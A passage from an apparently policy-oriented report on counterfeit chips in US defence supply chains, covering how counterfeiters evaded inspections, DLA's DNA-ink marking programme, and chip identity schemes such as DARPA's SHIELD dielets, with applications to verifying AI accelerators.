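A proper study would randomly sample parts as they arrive, including parts that nobody suspects. A laboratory would test them all identically, without knowing where they came from, and the researchers would add known fakes to measure how many it missed. They would also need parts bought before the rules took effect, perhaps from old stock in Pentagon warehouses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% fake to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 4,700 parts from each period, even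 with a perfect test. Fakes tend to arrive in batches, so each part should come from a different lot.

The study would also need a comparison group, since the trade might have changed for other reasons. For the 2014 rule, the group could be contractors not subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, although they often share suppliers with contractors that are. The 2016 rule covers almost every contractor that supplies electronic parts to the Pentagon, so the researchers would probably have to compare defence buyers with civilian ones.

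DLA already did some of the testing needed to estimate how common counterfeits were. Its laboratories ran 8,925 tests on electronic parts between October 2010 and March 2015, and some of DLA's testing used random samples of its stock. But it mixed the random tests with tests prompted by complaints or doubts about a supplier, and it didn't record which failures looked counterfeit. If it had kept the random tests separate and recorded which failures looked counterfeit, the Pentagon might have had a rough estimate from before and just after the 2014 rule.

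## How counterfeiters adapted to inspection

Reports of counterfeits can fall because the fakes have become good enough to pass inspection. One cause is adaptation, in which counterfeiters learn about a test and change the fake to get past it. Adaptation can look much like improvements in workmanship, such as better printing, that have nothing to do with testing. It can also look like displacement, in which counterfeiters switch to kinds of part that nobody tests. Buyers need to know which is happening because better printing only makes bad labels harder to spot, while adaptation can undermine any test that counterfeiters know about, and displacement calls for testing more kinds of part.

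There is good evidence that counterfeiters' workmanship improved. *Counterfeit Microcircuits* (Olney, 2011), a presentation by a reliability director at the chipmaker Analog Devices, contrasted older fakes, which had obvious sanding marks and labels that came off easily, with newer ones whose printing was excellent. But the chip industry's trade association told the U.S. Senate hearing that counterfeiting equipment had become cheaper and easier to buy, and better equipment improves labels whether or not anyone inspects them. A change is stronger evidence of adaptation to inspection if it takes extra money or effort and only helps defeat a particular check.

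### From acetone to the electron microscope

*New Techniques to ID Counterfeit ICs*, published in Circuits Assembly, is the fullest account of how counterfeiters altered chip surfaces and how inspectors tried to detect it. It was written by Thomas Sharpe, the distributor who visited Shantou, and Lawrence Kessler, the president of an acoustic-imaging company. They explained that inspectors had long wiped suspect chips with acetone, or with a milder mixture of mineral spirits and alcohol, because either would dissolve the usual counterfeit coating.

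In July 2009, Sharpe's company, SMT, found a coating that looked almost identical to a genuine surface and resisted both solvents. That September, Honeywell shared a method using a stronger, heated solvent. It removed the new coating but could also remove the topcoat that manufacturers put on most genuine chips. In January 2010, SMT refined the method with a different heated solvent, which removed the counterfeit coating and left the factory topcoat intact on every genuine part it tested.

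NASA's results with the same solvent were less encouraging. Shacka (2013), in *Evaluation of Solvent Resistance Tests for Counterfeit Part Detection*, tried four solvent tests on nine types of part that NASA believed were authentic. Acetone harmed none of them, but SMT's solvent damaged the packages of seven types and partly dissolved one of them, a resistor. Shacka concluded that SMT's solvent would probably cause false alarms on packages made of that resistor's material. He used only one part of each type per test, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the results show that a solvent strong enough to remove the new coating can also make a genuine part look suspect.

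Counterfeiters also found a way to avoid the solvent tests. *Testimony of Thomas Sharpe* (2011) described a process, which SMT had disclosed in June 2011, for removing a maker's markings without needing a new coating. With no coating to dissolve, inspectors have to look for damage to the surface itself. SMT was already doing this with an electron microscope when it tested GAO's purchases later that year. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) made surface texture a standard test. The day before the Senate hearing, SMT disclosed another counterfeiting process, for reconditioning the tops of ceramic parts.

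A pulse of ultrasound can show whether a chip's package is made of the expected plastic. Sharpe and Kessler reported that some makers of cloned chips had begun choosing plastics to match the genuine part's reading. Inspectors could still use a full acoustic image to look for the wrong die or metal frame inside.

Sharpe told the Senate that counterfeiters had designed the new surface treatments to evade known inspections. Hammond, who ran a parts distributor and had chaired the group behind an industry standard for distributors, agreed in *Acetone to Test for Blacktopping Doesn't Always Work in Counterfeit Detection* that counterfeiters had learned about the acetone test and adapted. Both men inferred this motive from the result. SMT itself believed that the counterfeiters had hardened the coating with heat to make it durable, so its resistance to acetone might have been partly a side effect.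 Sharpe and Kessler also stood to gain from the alarm, since their companies sold tested parts and imaging services. But Honeywell's work on a replacement solvent suggests that the new coating was a real problem for buyers too.

### Genuine chips as camouflage

Counterfeiters' response to sampling is more clearly an adaptation. Buyers often tested chips from the beginning, middle and end of a reel, and Senator Levin told the hearing that some counterfeiters put genuine chips in those places. Genuine chips cost more than fakes, so a counterfeiter has little reason to include them except to pass the test.

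The suppliers in China that sold L-3 its memory chips had an even easier task, because they chose the 18 chips to be tested. All 18 passed. The suppliers then sold L-3 another 10,000, which its process at the time let it accept without further tests. If 10% of those chips had been fake, a random sample of 18 would have included at least one fake about 85% of the time. But a seller who chooses the sample can include only genuine chips, however many fakes are in the order.

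To solve this problem, the buyer needed to choose the chips for testing at random from the delivered order. A more accurate laboratory test wouldn't have helped. An inspector visiting a data centre also needs to choose servers at random, because an operator who makes the selection can pick the ones with real accelerators inside.

### A seller with two test reports

Rogelio Vasquez ran a parts business called PRB Logics from his home in Orange County, California. From July 2009 to May 2016, he bought used chips that Chinese suppliers had sanded and remarked, and sold them as new. According to *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison for Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, he had a laboratory in China write both an accurate test report and a version that left out the visual inspection and the marking tests, which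 would have shown that the chips were used or remarked.

*Evaluating Risk*, Snider's article for ERAI, adds that the omitted tests included acetone tests that the chips had failed. Vasquez also put the shortened reports in shipments to convince American customs officers that the chips were genuine. His scheme ran for nearly seven years after SMT found the acetone-proof coating, yet he was willing to sell chips that an acetone test could expose. He didn't need better fakes as long as his customers relied on the report instead of repeating the tests.

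Vasquez's scheme began at about the time the new coating appeared, and for him changing the paperwork was an alternative to improving the chips rather than a later step. One case can't show whether counterfeiters in general were moving towards forged documents.

In August 2012, Vasquez sold counterfeit chips to a defence subcontractor, and they ended up in a classified Air Force weapon system. ERAI listed his company for suspect parts in 2011, 2012 and 2013, according to Heinichen's *Rogelio Vasquez Sentenced to 46 Months' Incarceration*. The subcontractor might have found a warning if it had checked ERAI's database before buying. However, Vasquez also used the alias "James Harrison" and had links to several other companies that ERAI had listed, so a search for one name could have missed the others.

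Undercover agents bought 106 chips from Vasquez between November 2015 and May 2016, for $91,580. They told him that some were for the B-1 bomber and gave him a date code to print on them. Vasquez told his supplier to use the code, which Xilinx, the supposed maker, had confirmed was fake. This showed that he knew the markings on the chips weren't original. GAO had used a similar trick when it ordered parts with invented numbers.

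Agents searched his home in May 2016. He pleaded guilty in January 2019, received a 46-month prison sentence that May, and agreed to forfeit 169,148 counterfeit chips. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor ERAI's articles explain what prompted the investigation in 2015, so it's unclear whether a buyer's inspection contributed to his capture.

### Moving to parts that nobody tests

If testing makes remarked chips harder to sell, counterfeiters could switch to components that SAE's visual tests don't focus on, or to a different kind of fake. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), a set of University of Florida lecture slides, criticises the test standards for addressing only recycled and remarked parts, and describes their electrical tests as too simple to detect counterfeit chips.

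Akhoundov's 2024 and 2025 reports on ERAI's records both found that counterfeiters were copying parts from a wider range of manufacturers, which may be a sign that inspection pushed them toward other products. But Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI’s Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025) interprets the 2024 change as counterfeiters responding faster to market demand. Demand would also explain the earlier rise in fake capacitors during a shortage. Counterfeiters seeking profit will often move to new products regardless of how buyers test them.

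ERAI's records would also miss most fakes of parts that nobody tests. To detect displacement, researchers would have to test samples of those parts before and after laboratories tightened their checks on chips, and compare the results with changes in demand.

### Do published standards teach counterfeiters?

Many people in the industry believed that counterfeiters were watching them. A Raytheon vice president told Senate investigators that by the time his company had learned how to test for a fake, counterfeiters had found a way around the test. ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China’s Role in Counterfeit Parts Entering DOD’s Supply* (2011) reported Sharpe's testimony that counterfeiters were changing their processes to get ahead of the inspections they knew about. A standard that anyone can buy may make evading inspection easier.

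However, AS6171 can't have taught counterfeiters to make an acetone-proof coating, because SAE published the standard seven years after SMT found such a coating. Older guides to inspection might have helped them, but they had other ways to learn. A seller can ask a customer who returns chips what was wrong with them. Vasquez could read his own laboratory's full reports. Neither Sharpe nor the Raytheon executive traced any particular change in the fakes to a published standard.

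Sharpe's conduct suggests he thought sharing methods was worth the risk. The year before he warned the Senate that counterfeiters were monitoring the industry, he and Kessler named SMT's improved solvent in a trade magazine and explained how to use it. *Symposium on Counterfeit Parts and Materials* (2017), from CALCE, a University of Maryland research centre, also lists him as a member of SAE's G-19 committee, which works on counterfeit parts.

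The main argument for publishing test methods is that a contract can't easily require a laboratory to perform a test it isn't allowed to know about, and an assessor needs a written method to check the laboratory's work against. Sharpe's testimony offers some support, since he said defence contractors had greatly expanded the tests they required from their suppliers. Those suppliers had to know what the tests were. Publication also lets other people find mistakes, as Shacka did when he tried SMT's solvent on NASA's parts.

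A secret test could be accredited if the assessor signed a confidentiality agreement, and a contract could require the test by referring to a restricted document. That might work for a few government laboratories, but it would be much harder with thousands of suppliers, any of which could leak the method or be selling fakes itself.

Buyers can also publish a minimum set of tests and keep additional tests private. Evertiq's *Black Top Test detects counterfeit parts* describes a commercial laboratory that supplements an industry inspection standard with higher magnification and other techniques. This approach makes sense, although the laboratory's stated belief that it can detect every recoated chip is advertising. Alternatively, a buyer can publish all its methods and keep secret only which chips it will test.

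### Checks that survive being known

A check stays useful if knowing how it works doesn't make it much easier to pass. The acetone test did not meet this standard because a counterfeiter can replace a chip's coating without affecting the valuable part inside.

A part's physical history is harder to change. A counterfeiter who knows how acoustic microscopy works may still be unable to repair the gaps that heat has opened inside a package. Some get around this by moving the old die into a new package, and Olney warned that these fakes are extremely difficult to detect. But a new package doesn't undo wear in the die's circuits. Tests for that wear should therefore stay useful longer than tests of the package, although the published ones still give many wrong results.

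A chip can prove that it holds a secret key without revealing the key, so a counterfeiter gains little from reading a description of the test. The old chips in these cases had no such keys, so these cases provide no evidence of how well keys resist attack. A key wouldn't stop someone from selling a salvaged chip as new, because the salvaged chip would still have its genuine key. The buyer would need a separate record showing that somebody had already used or scrapped the chip.

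Manufacturers' confidential production records were already helping customs officers identify counterfeits, because only the manufacturer knows which combinations of the lot, date and factory codes printed on a chip are real. The trade association told the Senate that manufacturers had been able to give customs officers a quick answer in almost 85% of cases. In 2008, customs began covering the codes in the photographs it sent to manufacturers, over concerns about disclosing confidential information. The association, which was lobbying to reverse the policy, said this made it virtually impossible to identify fakes from the photographs. The claim seems plausible, since manufacturers need to see the codes to check them against their records.

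A counterfeiter can beat a check of a chip's code by copying a valid code from a genuine chip. If thousands of chips share a code, the copy won't stand out. A registry that gives every accelerator its own number could expose a copy when the same number turns up in two places.

Inspectors could also use the trick that helped to convict Vasquez. When they ask a data centre to confirm which accelerators it holds, they could include a few serial numbers that the manufacturer never issued. A company that confirmed every number would be either signing the list without checking its machines or lying about what it had.

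## Marks applied after manufacture: the DNA ink programme

Laboratories test suspect chips for traces of counterfeiting. In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) tried instead to make genuine chips easier to recognise by requiring suppliers to mark them with ink containing plant DNA. The ink is hard to forge, but a valid mark identifies only the company that applied it, and that company may not have known where the chip came from.

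### How a DNA mark works

Applied DNA Sciences, a small biotechnology company in Stony Brook, New York, makes the marker and sells it as SigNature DNA. Scientific American's *Shorted Circuits* and Electronics360's *DNA Marking for Fighting the Fakes* (2014) describe how the company makes it. Marking and checking a chip takes six steps:

1. The company isolates strands of plant DNA, cuts them into segments and joins the segments in a new order. Each customer gets its own sequence.
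2. It mixes the DNA into ink, with an ingredient that glows under ultraviolet light.
3. The customer puts the ink on the chip's package, either as part of the normal printed markings or as a separate, invisible mark.
4. The customer keeps records that link the mark to the parts it has supplied.
5. An inspector shines an ultraviolet lamp or infrared laser on the chip. A glow shows only that a DNA mark "could be present", as Applied DNA Sciences' *Mark, validate and authenticate parts throughout government and military supply chains* puts it.
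6. To confirm the mark, the inspector swabs it and sends the swab to a laboratory. The company detects DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to identify. The laboratory then compares the result with the sequence on file.

The company's chief executive told Scientific American that DNA gives a false positive less than once in a trillion times. The arithmetic is plausible, because DNA has four chemical letters and a stretch of 20 letters therefore has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. But that figure covers only accidental matches, and a counterfeiter would copy a mark on purpose or take one from a genuine chip.

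The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade association, raised both possibilities in its *Public Comments* (2012). It also thought counterfeiters could easily imitate the glow, which would leave laboratory testing as the only serious check. Applied DNA had 27 employees at the time, 17 of them in operations, and the association doubted they could handle many requests.

### Trials and a mandate

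The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) learned of the technology in 2009, according to *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016). It began with a six-month pilot at a factory owned by the chipmaker Altera. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) reports that the trials covered about 14,000 parts at an American manufacturer, then more than 350,000 at a large factory overseas.

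The second phase also included SMT, Thomas Sharpe's company, which planned to mark chips it had inspected itself, according to DVIDS's *DLA, industry fight counterfeits with DNA technology*. Unlike Altera, which knew its chips were genuine because it had made them, SMT could rely only on its test results and its suppliers' documents.

In August 2012 DLA announced that from 15 November it would buy microcircuits (Federal Supply Class 5962) only if the supplier had marked them with SigNature DNA. The rule covered loose chips sold directly to DLA, but not chips mounted on boards or chips that contractors bought for their own products. In October DLA asked the industry for alternatives to SigNature DNA, but it refused to postpone the deadline.

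### Why manufacturers refused

DLA had little power over chipmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that the military accounted for less than 1% of the chip market, and that manufacturers sold only about 1% of that directly to the government. A manufacturer could lose all its sales to DLA with little effect on its business. In a poll at a standards meeting in January 2013, 19 of 21 makers of these microcircuits said they weren't pursuing DNA marking, and 13 of those had ruled it out completely.

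Lee Mathiesen, operations manager at the aftermarket chipmaker Lansdale Semiconductor, reported the poll in Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Guest viewpoint* (2013) and explained the cost. DLA's average order was fewer than 20 chips. Mathiesen believed that the new mark would count as rebranding under military specifications, so Lansdale would have to retest each marked batch, which would destroy 33 extra chips.

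| | Without DNA marking | With DNA marking |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at $50 each | 20 chips: $1,000 | 53 chips: $2,650 |
| Marking | None | $500 |
| Retesting | None | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,000** | **$8,150** |

These totals leave out $12,000 for auditing a marking company and revising Lansdale's quality plan, and $68,000 for the ink and other initial supplies, which DLA was going to pay.

Most of the increase depends on whether Mathiesen was right about retesting. The Defense Logistics Agency later replied that an additional mark doesn't by itself count as remarking, and that a manufacturer might need only limited tests, such as checking that the mark resists solvents. In that case the order might cost little more than $1,500.

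In February 2013 DLA agreed to reimburse each supplier for one marking licence a year. The licence included a unique mark, ink, detectors, training and monthly authentication reports, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) to reimburse semiconductor makers* (2013). The reimbursement helped independent distributors most. AERI's *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014) includes one distributor's estimate that getting ready cost more than $50,000 per distributor. The reimbursement didn't cover the retesting that manufacturers expected to need.

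Manufacturers also had technical objections. Most had replaced ink markings with laser engraving. Applied DNA said it could work with lasers, but that DLA had wanted ink. The Semiconductor Industry Association also worried that a new chemical might damage chips or force manufacturers to qualify them again. Its concern about testing was reasonable, although it had an alternative to promote, a €36 million European research project involving several large chipmakers. Trials with a few companies couldn't show how the ink would behave on thousands of products in different packages.

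On the day the mandate took effect, the association warned that the added cost could push DLA towards unauthorised sellers. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, an authorised aftermarket supplier, said this had happened. He said DLA had gone from buying 80% of these chips from authorised suppliers to buying 80% from brokers, and that its costs had doubled within six quarters (McHale 2015, *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent*).

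Deisz's figures should be treated with caution because his company competes with those brokers. Applied DNA's customers also included some manufacturers and authorised distributors, so not every authorised supplier refused. Applied DNA counted 17 companies marking chips, according to Professional Security. Still, if Deisz was even roughly right, a rule meant to keep out counterfeits steered DLA towards the sellers most likely to have them.

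### DLA takes over the marking

Mathiesen wrote in 2013 that DLA's director had flatly rejected a proposal for the agency to mark the chips itself. DLA had reversed that decision by September 2014, and on 15 December its Electronics Product Test Center in Columbus, Ohio, took over the marking. Suppliers sent their chips to Columbus, where staff marked them and forwarded them for distribution. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, DLA expected to mark about 85,000 chips a year and to save time and money.

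Moving the work removed the main reason for manufacturers to stay away, although Mathiesen still objected. He said that taking chips out of their individual packaging exposed them to damage, and that most manufacturers probably wouldn't honour a warranty on an altered chip. DLA was also marking chips that had come straight from their makers, which he considered pointless.

By September 2016 the centre had marked more than 120,000 chips, and more than 700,000 marked chips were in circulation, including those from the earlier trials and suppliers. DLA had considered extending the rule to connectors, bearings and other parts, according to Route Fifty's *DLA using botanical DNA to prevent tech counterfeiting* (2013), but the agency's 2021 contract notice still mentioned only microcircuits.

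### Evidence that the mark works

DLA defended the programme mainly with two results. One was a trial in which the laboratory confirmed the mark on every swab it received. This shows that the laboratory can recognise a good mark, but DLA didn't give the number of swabs, so readers can't tell how high the error rate might be. If a laboratory reads n marks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 3% after 100 swabs and 0.3% after 1,000. The trial also doesn't show how well the laboratory would detect forged marks.

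The other result came from Battelle, a large non-profit research organisation, which DLA engaged to defeat the mark. Electronics360 reports that Battelle had a year to study the patent application and other literature before it received 500 marked parts. It tried to defeat the marks on some of them, then returned all 500. Applied DNA correctly identified every mark as altered or unaltered.

This blind test was sensible, and better than a vendor's assurance. But every part started with a genuine mark, so as described it tested damage and tampering more than forgery. The Semiconductor Industry Association was worried that a counterfeiter could move ink from a genuine chip to a fake one, or copy the DNA. Copying is chemically possible, since the laboratory does it to detect the mark. The hard part for a counterfeiter would be finding the right sequence in the ink without knowing what to look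 for.

Neither result shows how many counterfeits the programme has stopped. The only public count appears to be in Applied DNA Sciences' 2013 press release, *New Technology, Based on Plant DNA, Thwarts Counterfeit Parts*, in which the company claimed that the programme had prevented three incidents. It didn't identify the parts or the sellers, or say whether the DNA or some other check had exposed the fakes. DLA's own announcements count marked chips rather than counterfeits stopped.

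### A valid mark on a fake chip

What a mark proves depends on who applied it.

| Who marks the chip | What a valid mark shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Original manufacturer | The manufacturer marked the chip | Whether someone has since used or damaged it |
| Distributor | The distributor handled the chip | Whether the distributor's source was honest |
| DLA's test centre | The chip passed through the centre | Whether the supplier's documents or tests were right |

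All three assume that nobody has moved or copied the mark.

The Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) purchasing rules allow it to buy a counterfeit that passes testing and give it a valid mark. During the supplier mandate, companies on DLA's list of approved testing suppliers didn't need full traceability documents. DLA's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance Program (CDAP)* describes a similar rule, which requires sellers of microcircuits to provide either traceability documents or a test report before shipping.

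If 5% of a supplier's chips are fake and its tests catch 80% of the fakes, about 1% of the chips that reach DLA will be fake, and marking them won't change that. If a repair depot swabs one of these fakes, the laboratory will correctly confirm the mark, and the depot may decide that it doesn't need to test the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned about this false sense of security.

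Salvaged chips present a similar problem. DLA says the mark lasts for the life of the chip, so a chip taken from a scrapped cockpit display could still have a valid one. If a counterfeiter sands the mark off, most buyers won't notice it's missing, because the vast majority of genuine chips never had one. A missing mark would be suspicious only in a place like a DLA warehouse, where every recent chip should be marked.

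The mark is more useful after someone has found a fake. Investigators used to struggle to identify the supplier of a chip that had left its packaging. DLA says they can now use a swab to find the supplier, contract, lot number and date the chip entered DLA's stock. They could then look for other chips from the same order before those fail. Applied DNA told McHale that its technology was a traceability tool and didn't stop counterfeits.

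Mathiesen doubted that the mark was precise enough even for tracing. He said the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) put the same mark on every chip, regardless of supplier. DLA's *CL20203002 DNA Markings* (2021), a notice for a new supply contract, called for at least four different marks a year. At 85,000 chips a year and 20 chips per order, DLA would handle about 4,250 orders, so each of four marks would cover more than 1,000. To identify a single order, investigators would need to combine the DNA with the part number and date code printed on the chip, or with some other code in the mark.

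Distributors could also use marks to check returns. If a distributor marked every chip before sale, it could easily catch a customer who kept the authentic chips and sent back unmarked salvaged ones. The distributor would know which mark to expect, and would have applied it when it still had good reason to trust the chips.

### The vendor leaves

The Semiconductor Industry Association had also objected to relying on one small company. In August 2012 Applied DNA reported less than $2 million in assets and enough money to operate until about November, when the mandate would begin. It survived, and DLA later said the company had proved its stability and that contingency plans existed in case a main supplier failed. In 2021, after repeated market research, DLA still considered Applied DNA the only company able to do the job.

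Applied DNA Sciences left the business on 13 February 2025. Its *Announces Exit of DNA Tagging and Security Products and Services Business Segment* (2025) reported that it had cut about 20% of its workforce, mostly tagging staff, to concentrate on making DNA for medicines. The company promised to keep serving "certain" existing customers. Securing Industry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business* said that sales had never grown much. According to a filing under the name BNB Plus Corp., tagging products brought in only about $595,000 in the year to September 2025, excluding services.

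On 21 April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) asked companies for new or alternative ways to trace individual microcircuits to their original vendor once they are out of their packaging. Its *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026) asks for technology at least as good as DNA marking, along with a five-year cost estimate. A second listing of the request, *RFI* (2026), names Applied DNA as the current provider and specifies a system that can mark up to 10,000 chips in seven days without damaging them. DLA did not commit to buying anything.

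The request came 14 months after the company announced its exit. The timing may have had more to do with DLA's contract, which the 2021 notice limited to five years, than with the exit. Whatever contingency plans DLA had, it was still looking for a replacement.

Finding new ink may be easier than continuing to verify the old marks. Hundreds of thousands of marked chips are in circulation, and some will be in service for decades. An ultraviolet lamp will still make the ink glow, but confirming a mark requires the reference sequence, the test method and the records that connect the mark to a supplier. Unless DLA has its own copies of all three, or a right to obtain them, it could become unable to check marks that are still intact.

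### Marking accelerators

Cost would matter much less for AI chips. Even in Mathiesen's example, marking added about $360 per chip, which is a lot for a $50 part but little for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Manufacturers would also find it harder to refuse to mark their chips. They could ignore DLA because it was a tiny customer, but an export law could stop Nvidia from selling unmarked accelerators abroad.

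But a mandate that named one company's product would create the same dependence on a much larger scale. If that company failed, the government would have to suspend the rule, stop exports, or accept marks that nobody could check. Before making any mark compulsory, the government should have a second qualified supplier and its own copy of everything needed to read existing marks. Huizenga's amendment is safer because it describes what a chip security mechanism must be able to show and lets companies choose the method.

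DNA ink would also be awkward to check in a data centre. An accelerator's package normally sits under a heat sink or cooling plate, so an inspector would have to shut down the server and take it apart to swab the package. A mark on the outside of the server would be easier to reach, but inspectors could not use it to verify the chips inside, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed.

A swab could confirm that an H200 came from Nvidia, but could not identify the individual chip. Nvidia could in theory give every chip its own DNA sequence, but each check would still need a swab and a laboratory test, whereas an electronic identifier inside the chip could be read in a fraction of a second.

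## Identity built into the chip or its package

Chipmakers can give a chip an electronic identity by storing a serial number or a secret key in it, or by measuring the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in every die. These identities differ mainly in how hard they are to copy.

### Numbers, keys and fingerprints

A manufacturer can write a serial number into permanent memory on the die, where any connected computer can read it. Sanding the package removes a printed number but not this one. But anyone who reads the number can copy it into another chip or write software that displays it. The chip industry body SEMI warns in *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* that counterfeiters already copy serial numbers as well as packaging.

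Valid chip identifiers aren't hard to find. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators through monitoring tools that their operators had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The tools showed each chip's model and unique identifier to anyone who connected.

An inspector can authenticate a chip that holds a secret key by challenge and response. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip combines it with the key, and the inspector checks the result. The key never leaves the chip, and a recorded response can't be reused because the next challenge will be different.

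A fingerprint comes from the die itself, because transistors and wires vary slightly in size and speed, even on one wafer. Engineers call a circuit or measurement that turns these variations into an identity a physically unclonable function (PUF). *DRAWNAPART* (2022), a paper on identifying computers by their graphics processors (GPUs), describes a well-known type called the arbiter PUF, which uses small differences in signal delay between copies of the same circuit. Typically, an input called the challenge selects two paths that should take equally long, a signal travels along each, and the circuit records which signal arrives first.

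The die is "unclonable" in that not even the manufacturer could deliberately make another with the same variations, but its readings can be copied. If a fingerprint is always the same, someone can record it once and have software send the recording, so a fingerprint, like a key, has to be checked with challenges that change.

| Form of identity | How an inspector checks it | What a copier needs |
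|---|---|---|
| Stored serial number | Reads it and looks it up | One reading |
| Secret key | Sends a random challenge and checks the response | The key, which the chip never sends |
| Fixed fingerprint | Compares it with an earlier reading | One recording, and control of the software that reports it |
| Fingerprint that varies with the challenge | Compares the response with one recorded earlier for the same challenge | A way to predict the chip's responses |

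### A chip smaller than a grain of sand

In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) programme to put a secret key into the package of almost any chip. It wanted to make counterfeiting too complicated and slow to be worth the money. The key would be in a dielet, a separate chip of 100 by 100 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair on each side. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) lists the goals for the dielet as up to 100,000 transistors, power use below 50 microwatts and a cost of a fraction of a cent.

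Northrop Grumman and the research institute SRI International led the two teams that developed the SHIELD dielet. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* describes Northrop Grumman's version, which was 20 micrometres thick and made with a 14-nanometre process. SRI's partners included Incyte, Tozny, Tyfone and the packaging company Kyocera.

The dielet has no battery, so a handheld reader powers it and communicates with it over the same radio link. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, explains that conventional radio tags connect to an external antenna, but SRI's dielet had two antennas on its own surface. An assembly plant could therefore put it in a package without wiring it to anything.

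DARPA also wanted sensors that would record attempts to unsolder the chip, open its package or take images of it. These sensors work without power, so tampering has to cause a lasting change that the dielet can report the next time a reader powers it. Serge Leef, a DARPA programme manager, said in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that the dielet could detect heat and X-rays, and that removing it would destroy it or set off the sensors.

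However, legitimate handling can also expose a chip to heat and X-rays, since a factory heats a chip to solder it to its first board and a laboratory following AS6171 may X-ray it. To distinguish these events from tampering, the system would need a suitable threshold or a record of when the chip was first installed and inspected.

Leef said the dielet cost less than one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. The silicon could well be that cheap. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If each dielet and the gap around it took up a square 150 micrometres wide, about three million would fit. At an assumed $5,000 per wafer, the silicon for each dielet would cost about 0.16 cents.

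Handling dielets is harder. The ones DARPA showed in 2015 were dummies that researchers used to practise cutting, sorting and placing such small pieces. A buyer would also have to pay for inserting the dielet, readers, and a server that might have to run for decades.

### One authentication exchange

Suppose a repair depot receives a memory chip with one of SRI's dielets in its package. While the dielet was still part of a wafer, the manufacturer gave it a 64-bit ID and a 256-bit secret key, and registered both with a central server. Later, someone recorded on the server which memory chip the dielet had gone into.

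The depot has a reader shaped like a wand and connected to a smartphone. A check works roughly like this:

1. The operator touches the wand to the package, and its radio waves power the dielet.
2. The dielet transmits its ID, which the phone forwards to the server.
3. The server looks up the matching key and picks a random number as the challenge. It encrypts that number with the key to work out the correct response.
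4. The wand sends the challenge to the dielet.
5. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its own copy of the key and transmits the result.
6. If the two results match, the phone displays a pass.

The response is r = E(k, c), where E is the encryption method, k is the key and c is the challenge. SRI used the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts 128 bits at a time. A fake that transmitted a valid ID would reach step 5 and then have to guess the response. If the response were 128 bits long, the chance of guessing it would be one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 340 trillion trillion trillion.

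Leef said the identity came from a PUF, which the manufacturer measured when it made the dielet, whereas Kane and colleagues describe an ID and key written into memory. Leef may have had Northrop Grumman's version in mind. Either way, the depot needs an internet connection and a working server, but not a golden sample or a trained inspector.

### From prototype to product

SRI built a working system with a dielet in a 228-pin Kyocera package alongside a Xilinx FPGA, a chip that customers can configure after buying it. A phone displayed a pass result, and the whole exchange took one or two seconds, including internet delays. Around 2019, Leef said SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. Level 9, the highest, means a system has been proven in actual use.

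These demonstrations show that the dielet can communicate and perform the encryption, but they are weaker evidence that it resists tampering. Neither Kane and colleagues nor Leef describes an outside team trying to remove a dielet intact, the way Battelle tried to defeat the DNA ink.

At that point DARPA was still looking for partners to put SHIELD into use. Leef said a large defence contractor was considering it for tracking parts, and he also mentioned a major new weapons programme and semiconductor companies interested in a licence. DARPA now lists the programme as complete but names no weapon or commercial product that uses the dielet. In April 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) still treated DNA marking as its existing method. SHIELD seems not to have become the Pentagon's usual check, though a contractor may have used it privately.

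DARPA's programme page gives no reason for this, but the experience with DNA ink suggests one. DLA could ink finished chips itself, but the assembly plant has to insert a dielet before it seals the package. Most of those plants are overseas, and the military is too small a customer to insist that they do it.

SHIELD also came too late for the chips that depots have most trouble buying. Genuine memory chips that went out of production in 2005, including those still on brokers' shelves, have no dielet.

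### The binding problem

When the depot's phone shows a pass, the operator knows the dielet is genuine. The pass is evidence about the memory chip only if nobody could have paired that dielet with a different chip. Every tag has this weakness, including the stickers in the Super Micro case.

A counterfeiter might take the dielet from a broken genuine chip and put it in a fake. To prevent this, DARPA sought to make the dielet so fragile that it would break on removal. The counterfeiter could instead leave the dielet in place and replace the die beside it, but that would require opening the package, which the sensors should record.

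Neither defence helps if a dielet was paired with the wrong part from the start, because the server's record of the pairing is only as reliable as the company that entered it. An assembly plant with spare dielets could seal them into packages with rejected dies and register each pair as genuine.

A salvaged chip would still have its own working dielet, so it would pass unless the heat sensor had recorded the unsoldering or the server showed that somebody had already installed the chip.

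Putting the key on the main die makes it much harder to separate the identity from the part. DARPA took this approach in its next programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, which aimed to add security circuits automatically during chip design. Leef acknowledged that chips with the strongest protection might be larger, more expensive or slower.

### Keys in data-centre accelerators

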